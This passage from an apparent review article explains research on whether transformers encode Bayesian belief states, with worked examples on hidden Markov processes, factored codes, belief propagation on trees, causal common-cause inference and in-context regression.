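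With the coins, counting heads and tails was enough, but here the order matters too. The probability of the first state is 0.404 after a "1" followed by a "0", and 0.505 after a "0" followed by a "1". The observer can also never become certain, since even an endless run of 1s raises the belief no higher than 0.851.

### A fractal of beliefs

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a three-state process called Mess3. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its current state's own symbol (A, B or C) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075. Because the process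 moves before it emits, an observer updates its belief for the transition first and then for the symbol.

An observer who starts at the centre of the triangle and sees A has beliefs of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If B comes next, they become 36%, 59% and 5%. Seeing an A always leaves the first state with a probability of at least 37%, whatever the observer believed before. The update for A shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one towards one corner, and the updates for B and C do the same towards the other two. Each state has a probability of one third at the centre, so none of the smaller triangles contains it, and there is a hole in the middle. Each possible next symbol shrinks this whole picture, including the hole, into its own smaller triangle. Every further symbol adds holes at a finer scale, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

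The sequences are strings such as ABABCAB, which don't resemble this shape. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol and then ran every possible input through it, including all 59,049 sequences of ten symbols. For each input they calculated the exact belief and recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. A linear probe trained to predict the beliefs from those numbers closely reproduced the fractal.

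A probe can produce a pattern that the network doesn't contain, so the researchers ran several controls. They fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was similar on both. When they assigned the same set of beliefs to the wrong inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre. They also repeated the analysis at earlier stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

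These controls don't rule out the possibility that the network encodes only its prediction of the next symbol. In Mess3, different beliefs always give different probabilities for the next symbol, so such a network could produce much the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer has to work out where each group of three begins. There are 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and were only loosely related to the distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, however, the probe needed the activations of all the layers together, because no single layer represented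 the beliefs well.

Shai and colleagues explain that a network would keep more information than it needs to predict the next symbol because two beliefs can lead to the same prediction for that symbol but different predictions for later ones. For recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from one symbol to the next, an existing theorem implies that the best possible predictor must keep all the information from the past that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize an equivalent result for transformers. A network also doesn't have to represent the beliefs linearly to predict well. They cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without doing so.

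A successful probe is also weaker evidence of learning than it may seem. The preprint *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared two-layer transformers trained on processes with four hidden states to identical networks with random initial weights. The table shows the KL divergence between the exact beliefs and those recovered by a linear probe, so lower is better.

| Symbols' information about the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols, no network |
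|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Low | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Recent symbols largely determine the belief in these processes, and even a random transformer passes them on in a form that a linear map can use. A linear probe could therefore recover the belief even if the network had not learned to compute it. For Mess3, the probe's fit improved during training, which partly answers this objection, but Shai and colleagues' controls did not include a probe that used only the recent symbols.

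### How attention replaces the recursion

The exact update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before. Attention computes all positions at the same time, so within a layer no position can use the previous position's result. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a single attention layer could do instead and checked their predictions in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3.

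At each position, attention adds up vectors from that position and the earlier ones. In their account, the vector from each position depends only on the symbol there, so the belief that attention can build is a sum of separate corrections:

belief at position d = π + Σₛ [P(state at d | symbol at s) − π]

Here π contains the long-run probabilities of the states, which are the best guess about the current state before any symbols arrive. Each bracket is the change that one symbol would make to that guess if it were the only symbol seen.

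In the two-state example, π is 0.5. A "1" that has just appeared adds 0.182, and a "1" one step earlier adds 0.145, because each transition multiplies a symbol's influence by 0.8. The next table compares this sum with the exact belief in the first state.

| Symbols seen | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 1, 1 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 1, 0 | 0.404 | 0.423 |
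| 0, 1 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The sum works well for short, mixed sequences, but four 1s in a row push it above 1, too high to be a probability. Each "1" contributes its full correction, even though the fourth adds little information after the first three. A nonlinear step after attention has to correct the sum, and in a transformer the small network in each layer can do this.

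This is close to what Piotrowski and colleagues found. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most and uses no information about beliefs. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections. After the small network, they formed a different fractal that matched the exact beliefs. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the three corners of the triangle, one for each symbol. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the theory predicts that the attention paid to a symbol n steps back should shrink as (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x at 0.15, each step back multiplied the attention by about 0.55, as predicted.

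The theory also predicted when a single attention head (one of the units that carry out attention in parallel) would not be enough. If x is above 1/3, the process is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay in its current one. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a symbol should count in favour of its state at one distance and against it at the next. One head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head learned a distorted version of the geometry and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads, one raising the belief and the other lowering it, matched the theory.

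These results show more about the computation than a probe can, because the theory specified the intermediate steps as well as the final belief. The fit was imperfect, and the theory gave the wrong sign for the symbol vectors at the first two positions. The fit was closest when each state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. A progress report from Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, also describes the match after attention as good but imperfect.

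The account also needs changes to apply to the three-bit process. Any two of its bits are uncorrelated, so a network that added up the separate evidence from each bit would always give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1. To do better, it has to combine bits first. The peer-reviewed version by Piotrowski and colleagues does extend the analysis of Mess3 to deeper transformers, where later layers refine the first layer's result.

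At each position, a one-layer network computes its belief about the hidden state directly from the symbols, without using the beliefs it computed at earlier positions. Its beliefs can still come close to those of an observer who updates the previous belief after each symbol.

### Wind tunnels with a known posterior

Mess3 is one fixed process, so a network can store the process's probabilities in its weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, preprint, December 2025) uses tasks, called Bayesian wind tunnels, that have far too many cases to memorise but a correct posterior available for every input. The experiments with rotations and arbitrary rules in the previous section later used the same method.

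In one task, each sequence follows a new one-to-one rule on 20 symbols, chosen from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. The ideal predictor spreads its probability evenly over the outputs that have not yet appeared. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A header gives the model's transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to apply the model but not discover it.

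Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the average difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact one. Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters had an error of 0.003 bits on the rules and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models. Because two different distributions can have the same entropy, they also calculated the KL divergence, which was about 0.0008 for new inputs on the rules and 0.0001 on the hidden Markov models. On sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training, the entropy error for hidden Markov models rose smoothly to 0.029 bits. A network that had only memorised a procedure for 20 steps would probably have failed abruptly after that.

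Multilayer perceptrons of the same size, which have no attention or recurrence, did far worse. Although they received the whole context at once, their errors were 1.85 bits on the rules and about 0.4 bits on the hidden Markov models.

To explain such differences, Agarwal and colleagues separate three operations. Accumulation adds new evidence about a cause that stays fixed, as in the task with rules. Transport carries a belief forward while the hidden state changes. Binding retrieves an earlier item by its content, which they tested by showing 16 pairs of symbols and later asking for one symbol's partner. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and Mamba, a newer kind in which the current input controls how the state changes.

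| Architecture | Accumulation: error in bits | Transport: error in bits | Binding: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that transformers can perform all three operations, Mamba the first two, LSTMs only the first, and multilayer perceptrons none. Their results don't fully support this. Mamba's 97.8% accuracy on binding, reached with 2.5 times as much training, suggests that binding was harder for Mamba but not beyond it. The LSTM's failure at transport is also less clear-cut. Shai and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks do represent the belief geometry of Mess3 and the three-bit process. The wind tunnel also required the LSTM to use probabilities from the header, so its difficulty may have been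 in retrieving them. Agarwal and colleagues themselves limit the claim to what each architecture achieved under their training procedure.

The training procedure clearly matters. The transformer's transport error in the table is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits measured in the main experiment, although the two networks were almost the same size. Agarwal and colleagues say the network in the main experiment had been optimised for the task. They also describe its training target in two ways, as the next symbol and as the probabilities of the current hidden state. If the target was the hidden-state probabilities, the training specified which hidden variable to track, and the result is weaker evidence of what a network can learn from prediction alone.

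### From decodable to used

As with the probability of rain in the garden example, only an intervention can test whether a network uses a belief that a probe finds. If the network for the two-state process uses the belief, changing the activations so that the probe gives 0.404 instead of 0.682 should lower the predicted probability of a "1" from 0.641 to 0.502.

Shai and colleagues only read activations, and they say they did not directly test whether the network uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Piotrowski and colleagues read both activations and weights, and their comparison of one and two heads tests their mechanism. But they did not edit a belief in a trained network and measure the effect on its output.

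Agarwal and colleagues did intervene on the network by removing parts of it. In the task with rules, removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. They also trained a version for hidden Markov models with no attention in the top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on the longest sequences. These experiments identify parts that the computation depends on, but they don't establish that those parts encode a belief, because removing a part disrupts any information that passes through it.

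X replaced activations instead of removing them. He grouped each network's activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the four hidden states, and then replaced one activation with another from a different sequence. When the symbols were informative, a replacement from a different cluster changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.236, compared with 0.009 for one from the same cluster. With moderately informative symbols, the figures were 0.080 and 0.007. With uninformative symbols, the difference nearly vanished.

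He also replaced activations with the average for a chosen state. With informative symbols, this reduced the divergence between the network's predictions and that state's true symbol probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. The activations in a cluster therefore affect predictions roughly as its hidden state would. But each replacement included the whole activation vector, along with anything the network had already computed about the next symbol, so the experiment can't isolate the belief as the cause.

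A more selective edit changes only the directions that encode the belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) makes this edit in a transformer that tracks several hidden processes. The study replaces the belief about one process and compares the new output with the Bayesian prediction for the edited belief. Some edits mix the original and replacement beliefs to test whether the output changes gradually with the belief.

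Even this kind of edit has a confound. Changing a belief along some directions directly changes the next symbol's probabilities, and a network that kept only those probabilities could respond correctly to such changes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this in pretrained language models by also changing beliefs along directions that leave the next prediction the same. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that replacing decoded beliefs steers such models' outputs.

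All these tests compare the network with an exact belief, and computing that belief soon takes a lot of work as the number of hidden processes grows. A general belief about ten two-state processes takes more than a thousand numbers, as does the full table for ten yes-or-no variables, but the residual stream in Shai and colleagues' network holds only 64. If the processes are independent, ten separate beliefs are enough.

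## How networks learn separate parts, trees and causal graphs

A belief about a three-state process takes two numbers, because its three probabilities add up to 1. Two such processes have nine joint states, so a general belief about both takes eight numbers. If the processes are independent, four numbers are enough, because an observer can multiply the separate probabilities to get each joint probability. For example, if the observer gives one process a 70% chance of being in its first state and the other a 30% chance of being in its second, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For N independent processes, a factored code, which keeps a separate belief about each process, needs 2N dimensions, while a joint code needs 3^N − 1.

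The factored code is exact only if the observations leave the beliefs independent, and in the garden example they don't. Given wet grass, the probability that it rained is 46% and the probability that the sprinkler was on is 69%. Multiplying these gives a 32% chance that both happened, but the exact answer is 15%.

### Five processes in one stream

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on data from five independent processes run side by side, three of them versions of Mess3 and two with four symbols each. At each step, the five symbols form one of 432 combinations. Each combination is a single token with an arbitrary number, so nothing about the token indicates that it stands for five separate symbols. A marker for the start of a sequence brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens.

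Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations of a four-layer transformer. After training on next-token prediction, 11 were enough. An ideal factored code would need 10, while an ideal joint code, which would vary in 242 dimensions, would need 135. Linear probes also recovered the belief about each process. Wider networks, with up to 480 dimensions, gave similar results, which suggests that the code wasn't small just because this network's 120-dimensional residual stream couldn't fit the whole joint code.

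To find out whether the five beliefs occupied separate directions, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed. The processes used a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and spanned 12 together, so their directions overlapped little. This separation was already present in the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

The architecture may be part of the reason. A transformer gives each possible next token a score and then exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Exponentiating turns a sum of scores into a product of probabilities, and the joint probability of independent processes is such a product. This output step therefore makes independent parts easy to express, even though nobody specified in advance that there were five processes.

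In the next experiment, Shai and colleagues randomly replaced a fixed share of the tokens, on average, before showing them to the network. A genuine token gives evidence about all five processes, while a random one gives none. Because an observer can't tell which kind it has seen, its beliefs about the five processes become dependent on each other, and a factored code loses some accuracy. At every noise level, the networks still dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise, they stayed near that number. With more noise, they slowly added dimensions and their predictions improved. Recurrent networks also tended to learn factored codes, though the pattern was less clear in the wider ones.

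Shai and colleagues interpret the early drop as evidence of an inductive bias towards factoring. It could also reflect a more general tendency for training to pick up strong patterns before weak ones. A network would then learn how each process behaves before it learns the fainter correlations between beliefs. The data fit this explanation fairly well, because the activations briefly occupied even fewer dimensions than the factored code needs.

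### Parts that influence each other

The parts of real systems are rarely independent. Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on a chain in which each process depends on the outputs of those before it, and it still learned a factored code. *Beliefs in feedback* covers two processes that each take the other's output as input. As long as the observer sees both outputs, the joint belief remains a product of two separate beliefs, because the observer can use those outputs to update its belief about one process without knowing the hidden state of the other.

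Linear probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly from a trained transformer (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing one belief while leaving the other alone, as described in the previous section, moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the Bayesian answer. This is direct evidence that the network uses the two beliefs separately, but this kind of edit did not work well for every process tested.

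A sharper test of the number of dimensions used larger groups of processes, each passing its output to the next as in the game of telephone. For N processes, a joint code needs 9^N − 1 dimensions in total and a factored code needs 8N. With three, four and five processes, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance was within one of the prediction for a factored code. A joint code would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions to account for the same share.

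Hiding one process's outputs should remove the advantage, because the observer then has to guess what the visible process received. In one family of examples, hiding them increased the exact belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. Trained networks needed an average of 16 dimensions with both outputs visible and 27 with one hidden, with an increase in all ten paired comparisons. Whether a network separates two parts therefore depends on which outputs are visible, as well as on whether the parts exist.

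A data stream may also have more than one set of parts. *Beliefs in feedback* proves that any pair of data streams can be described as two processes in feedback, though the description saves dimensions only when the processes are small. Where a stream has several such descriptions, nobody has shown which one a transformer would learn. Networks trained on messier data may not divide it cleanly at all, and can learn fractured representations, in which one idea is spread over unrelated pieces.

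### Broad categories before narrow ones

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) gave an exact form of the idea that training learns strong patterns first, using a much simpler network. They wanted to explain the order in which children and the small semantic network from the first section learn categories.

A canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, breaks a table of these items and properties into four patterns of covariation. One is what all the items share, another contrasts animals with plants, and the last two contrast the canary with the salmon and the oak with the rose. Each pattern has a strength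 s, based on how much of the table it accounts for.

Saxe and colleagues studied a deep linear network, which has a hidden layer but no nonlinear steps. The strength a with which the network has learned a pattern is the product of a weight b in one layer and a weight c in the next. Gradient descent on squared error changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

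db/dt = c(s − a) and dc/dt = b(s − a)

If the two weights start equal, a = b², and so

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so stronger patterns grow faster. Each pattern then levels off at its full strength. In a network with no hidden layer, the equation is da/dt = s − a, and every pattern approaches its full strength at the same relative pace. The table shows when each pattern is half learned, in arbitrary units of time, if a starts at 0.001 in the deep network and at zero in the one with no hidden layer.

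| Pattern | Strength s | Half learned, with hidden layer | Half learned, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

Learning broad splits before narrow ones therefore depends on the network having at least two layers and small starting weights, and also on the data. Saxe and colleagues proved that when properties arise by a branching process, with occasional changes along the branches, the broad splits account for more of the covariation than the narrow ones.

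The same mathematics explains why the network makes some childlike mistakes. When it has learned only what the items share, its output for whether a salmon flies is 0.25, the average over all four items. Once it has separated animals from plants, the output rises to 0.5, because the network still treats the canary and the salmon alike. The output falls to zero only when the network distinguishes the two.

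Kemp and Tenenbaum's algorithm would describe these items with an explicit tree, whereas the linear network contains only two matrices of weights. Saxe and colleagues also analysed data generated from several other forms, including rings and grids, and found each form reflected in the similarities between the network's internal vectors. This supports McClelland's side of the 2010 exchange on how structure can emerge, but the network doesn't represent probabilities or infer hidden causes.

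### Passing messages on a tree

Suppose a lost manuscript had either word A or word B at a certain place, with equal probability. Two scribes each made a copy, and both copies are also lost. Two more scribes copied each of those, and these four manuscripts survive. Each scribe copies the word correctly with probability 0.8 and otherwise writes the other word. Manuscripts 1 and 2, copied from the same lost copy, have A. Manuscript 3, copied from the other lost copy, has B. Manuscript 4 was copied from the same source as manuscript 3 but is damaged at that place. Which word did it have?

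Belief propagation gets the exact answer by passing messages along the branches. This avoids listing every combination of words in the lost manuscripts, a list that grows exponentially with the number of lost manuscripts. Each message is a pair of numbers showing how well the evidence on one side of a link fits A and how well it fits B. The algorithm multiplies messages where they meet and weakens each one as it crosses a link, to allow for copying errors.

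| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript 1 sends to its source | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Manuscript 2 sends to the same source | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| That source multiplies the two and rescales | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| The source sends to the original | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| The original sends to the other lost copy | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Manuscript 3 sends to that copy | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| That copy multiplies the two and rescales | 0.33 | 0.67 |
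| It sends to manuscript 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The probability that manuscript 4 had B is 60%. Based on manuscript 3 alone, it would be 68%. The two As in the other half of the tree lower the probability, but their evidence passes through three lost manuscripts and weakens at each link. A simple count of two As against one B would have favored A, the less likely reading.

### Learning the tree level by level

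Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, judged trained transformers against belief propagation. Their trees have a root, three more hidden levels and 16 visible symbols at the bottom. Every node holds one of four symbols, and each hidden node randomly produces an ordered pair of children with probabilities that depend on its own symbol. A given pair can come from only one parent symbol, so the 16 visible symbols determine the whole tree. There are about a billion ways to fill in the hidden nodes, but belief propagation needs only one pass up the tree and one down.

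They also devised hierarchical filtering, a way to remove the upper levels. They draw the nodes at a chosen level independently given the root, keeping each node's own probabilities the same. Below that level, the tree branches as usual. With the strongest filtering, the 16 symbols are independent once the root is known. Weaker filtering leaves correlations within blocks of two, four or eight symbols, and without filtering they extend over the whole sequence. Each version has its own belief propagation algorithm, which is optimal for that version and makes predictable errors on the others.

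Four-layer transformers learned either to name the root or to fill in one masked symbol. With enough data, they approached the best possible accuracy on both tasks. For masked symbols, their probabilities also closely matched the exact ones, as expected from the log-loss argument. Tests on data that differ from the training data are more informative. A network trained on full trees and tested on filtered ones was as accurate as belief propagation that wrongly assumes a full tree. On sequences of random symbols, which are very unlike the training data, the match was looser but still close.

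During training, the networks learned the levels one at a time, from the bottom up. Their predictions were closest first to those of the algorithm for the most heavily filtered trees, then to those of the algorithm that includes pairs, then the one that includes blocks of four, and so on. The masked-symbol task took roughly a thousand passes through the data, compared with about ten for naming the root, because it gives the network no direct information about the top of the tree.

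In both cases the network learns the stronger statistical pattern first, even though the order here runs from local to distant and the order in Saxe and colleagues' work runs from broad to narrow. In the table of items and properties, the broadest distinctions account for the most covariation. In the sequences, neighbouring symbols are the most strongly related, and distant ones are only weakly related. The proof for linear networks doesn't extend to transformers, so this description fits both results but doesn't show that they have the same cause.

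#### Inside the trained networks

In the masked-symbol networks, each position attended mostly to its neighbours in early layers and to larger blocks in later layers, as one would expect. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained small probes to identify a symbol's hidden ancestors from the vector at its position. A probe placed after n layers did well on ancestors up to about n levels above the symbol, and worse on higher ones.

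These probes were small nonlinear networks, so they might have computed some of the information themselves instead of reading it from the transformer. This is less likely because probes trained in the same way did better at some layers than at others, and they failed on the upper levels when the transformer had learned from filtered trees, which lacked those levels.

The trained networks had four layers, but ordinary belief propagation on these trees takes four steps up and four down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that does both in four layers by storing extra intermediate results at each position. This takes 28 numbers per position and the trained networks had 128, so weights that carry out belief propagation exist for networks of this size. They point out that this doesn't explain exactly what the trained networks compute, since they chose parts of the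 construction to be easy to interpret and didn't impose any of those choices in training. In the root task, a three-layer network did nearly as well as a four-layer one, which also suggests that having one layer per level is convenient but not required.

This is good but indirect evidence for the strongest claim in the first section, that a network reaches its answers by steps that correspond to inference. The network's outputs match those of belief propagation, including the errors, and the ancestors can be read from it in the expected order. But the experiments did not test whether replacing an encoded ancestor changes the prediction as belief propagation requires. The trees were also easier than those of a language, because they all had the same shape and a symbol's position determined its place in the tree. Parsing a sentence also requires finding the tree's shape. Garnier-Brun and colleagues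 cite earlier work in which transformers had difficulty matching the optimal parser when a grammar was highly ambiguous.

### A common cause and its two effects

The variables in a graph like the garden's have no natural order, unlike the items in a sequence. In earlier experiments on causal structure, a symbol often depended on another a fixed number of places back, so a network could predict well by learning which position to attend to, and its attention would automatically resemble the causal graph. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026, preprint) avoids this by shuffling the order.

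The data come in groups of three symbols. One symbol represents a cause, or parent, that is either plus or minus. The other two represent its effects, or children, and each child independently matches the parent with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order. There are three contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each has its own six symbols.

In one context, training included predicting the parent after one child and children after the parent, but never the parent after both children. To make that prediction, the network has to apply the method of combining two pieces of evidence that it learned in the other two contexts. With p at 0.8, one plus child makes a plus parent 80% likely. Two plus children should make it 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, likely, and one plus and one minus child should leave it at 50%. Each plus child adds λ = log(p/(1 − p)) to the log odds of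 a plus parent, and each minus child subtracts λ, so two plus children give 2λ.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers, 15 for each choice of held-out context, each with 4,051 parameters. In the held-out case, the networks' divergence from the exact answer was about ten times their overall average, but far below that of a random baseline. Their log odds were right after one child but fell short of 2λ after two children that agreed. The networks had therefore learned to add up evidence, and this carried over to new symbols, but they added too little. Mohammadpour and Franke used each network from the point in training when it was closest to exact Bayes on separate validation data, so the results describe the networks at their best.

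#### Counting by shrinking

The network's mechanism differs from the textbook calculation. The vector for each symbol has one part for its role (parent, first child or second child) and another for its value (plus or minus). Only one of the two attention layers is useful, and it roughly averages the symbols seen so far. The average value part is the same after two children with value plus as after one, so at this stage the average gives the direction of the evidence but not its amount.

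The amount comes from layer normalisation, a routine step at the end of the network that rescales each vector to a standard size. The three role parts add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. If the parts are equal in length, that average is half as long as each part. The whole vector is therefore shorter with two children, and rescaling stretches it more. This also stretches the value part, which makes the prediction more confident. If the children disagree, their value parts cancel, leaving no value part to stretch. In the held-out context the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains why the networks were underconfident there.

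Mohammadpour and Franke then intervened on the networks by adding to the value part, as though more evidence had arrived. In a structured model, a change in belief about the parent must also change the prediction for a child that has not appeared yet. With p at 0.8, raising the probability of a plus parent from 50% to 80% should raise the probability of a plus child to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The two predictions moved together in nearly this way over a range of interventions, most closely with p at 0.9. This is good evidence that the networks perform inference, because changing one internal quantity changed both predictions in nearly the proportion that Bayes' rule requires.

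The networks learned that the children are unrelated once the parent is known. After the parent had appeared, reversing the value of one child barely changed the prediction for the other, while reversing the parent moved it by 56 percentage points on average, against an exact figure of 60. But the results are not evidence that the networks learned the direction of the arrows. A chain in which the first child causes the parent and the parent causes the second child would produce exactly the same data, so no learner could tell the two graphs apart using these sequences, as Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge. The parent was also visible in most of the training data, unlike the rain in the garden records. As a next step, the researchers suggest testing causes that never appear in the data.

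### Estimating a graph's probabilities from examples

The networks so far stored their graph's probabilities in their weights. *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the graph the same but changes its probabilities from one input to the next, so the network has to estimate them in context. A Bayesian network is a graph like the garden's, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents.

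Cao and colleagues first prove that a transformer with two layers can do this for any such graph. Suppose the input lists rain, sprinkler, street and grass for 100 nights, and the transformer must predict whether the grass is wet on a new night when it rained, the sprinkler was off and the street was wet. The first layer erases every variable that is not a parent of the grass, here the street. The second layer finds the past nights with the same rain and sprinkler values, about 14 of them, and attends equally to each to compute the fraction with wet grass. This fraction is the maximum likelihood estimate, the "MLE" of the title.

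A method needs much less data if it ignores irrelevant variables. Suppose each record also contained ten irrelevant coin tosses. The constructed network would still use all 14 of those nights, but a method that looked for past nights matching in every column would usually find none of them, because each would have only about a one in a thousand chance of matching on all ten tosses.

The two-layer construction shows only that suitable weights exist. In separate experiments, Cao and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on chains, trees and a more general graph, with new random probabilities for each input. With 100 examples per input, the trained networks became about as accurate as maximum likelihood with the true graph, and they needed fewer examples than the method that matches every column. So training found weights that use the graph. But the experiments compared only accuracy, so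 they do not show that the six-layer networks select parents and then count matches, as the two-layer construction does.

The trained networks also differed from maximum likelihood when no past example matched. Maximum likelihood then gave no answer, but the networks still made sensible predictions and sometimes did better than the method they supposedly simulate. An ideal Bayesian predictor would also behave like this, because it can fall back on its prior. When there are plenty of examples, accuracy alone can't distinguish maximum likelihood from Bayesian prediction, because both usually give the same answer.

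Success also depended on the training. Cao and colleagues started with the first two variables and added another each time the loss had fallen far enough, which gave the networks some help with the order of the graph. Networks trained with only 5 or 10 examples per input did not learn to use the graph well. When tested with many examples, they did worse than the column-matching method on a variable with two parents and other, irrelevant predecessors. The theorem does not predict this failure, because the two-layer construction works for any number of examples.

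### Whether every transformer is already a Bayesian network

In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, a single-author preprint from March, Coppola (2026) makes the much bolder claim that every transformer whose small networks use the sigmoid performs belief propagation, whatever its weights. The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve that can turn a sum of log odds into a probability, as with the coins. Attention can collect the evidence to be added up, so these transformers do resemble belief propagation.

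The general theorem, however, provides little evidence about learning. For any set of weights, Coppola defines a graph whose nodes are the input positions, whose links are the attention weights and whose update rule is the one the small network applies. One layer of the transformer is then one round of weighted belief propagation on that graph. He describes the proof as definitional, and argues that the theorem's content is that the two computations are the same. But the theorem applies equally to random weights, so it can't be used to tell whether a network has learned about rain and sprinklers or has learned nothing. The nodes need not correspond to any cause in the world, and the answers need not be correct posteriors for any data. Coppola checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. This guards against errors in the derivation, but it doesn't show that the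 defined graph means anything.

He also sets a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out exact belief propagation on a graph supplied in the input. Like the constructions by Garnier-Brun and Cao and their colleagues, this shows what a transformer can represent, but not what training produces.

Coppola ran an experiment on the smallest possible case, two yes-or-no variables joined by one table of four numbers. He trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random tables and tested it on 2,000 more. Its probabilities differed from the exact ones by less than 0.001 on average. He concludes that gradient descent finds the weights of belief propagation, but he reports only the errors in the outputs and doesn't compare the learned weights to the constructed ones. He also used the exact posteriors as training targets, so the network never had to discover from observations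 that there was a posterior to compute.

According to Coppola's uniqueness theorem, a sigmoid transformer must have the constructed weights if it gives exact posteriors for every possible input on a graph encoded in a particular way. This doesn't close the gap, because a trained network with small errors doesn't meet that condition, and quite different weights could produce errors just as small. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks, for example, learned a solution far from the obvious one. They add up evidence by averaging it and then rescaling a vector that has become shorter.

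## When a network recalls its training tasks instead of inferring new ones

Suppose a researcher reuses the same 1,000 random coins for all her training records. As with the 0.5 and 0.8 coins earlier, the ideal predictor under log loss relies on the list of training coins, which helps little with a coin that isn't on it. But a network could predict almost as well on the training coins by learning the wider family, in which a bias may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

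A network trained on any finite set of tasks could either recall those tasks or infer new ones, and each option has its own ideal Bayesian predictor. The memorising predictor spreads its prior probability equally over only the training tasks. The generalising predictor's prior is the whole distribution that those tasks came from. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, object to the word "memorising" because this predictor stores tasks, not training sequences. It still has to infer which stored task produced a new sequence.

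### Regression from a limited list

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting with exact formulas for both predictors, the one that recalls training tasks and the one that infers new ones. A task is a vector w of eight weights, which turns an input x into an output y = w·x plus noise. The network sees up to 16 input-output pairs from one task and predicts each output from its input and the earlier pairs. The researchers drew M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution and trained the network only on those, with new inputs and noise in every sequence. The loss was squared error, so the ideal prediction uses the posterior mean of w.

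For the memorising predictor, this is a weighted average of the M training vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. For the generalising predictor, the posterior mean is ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

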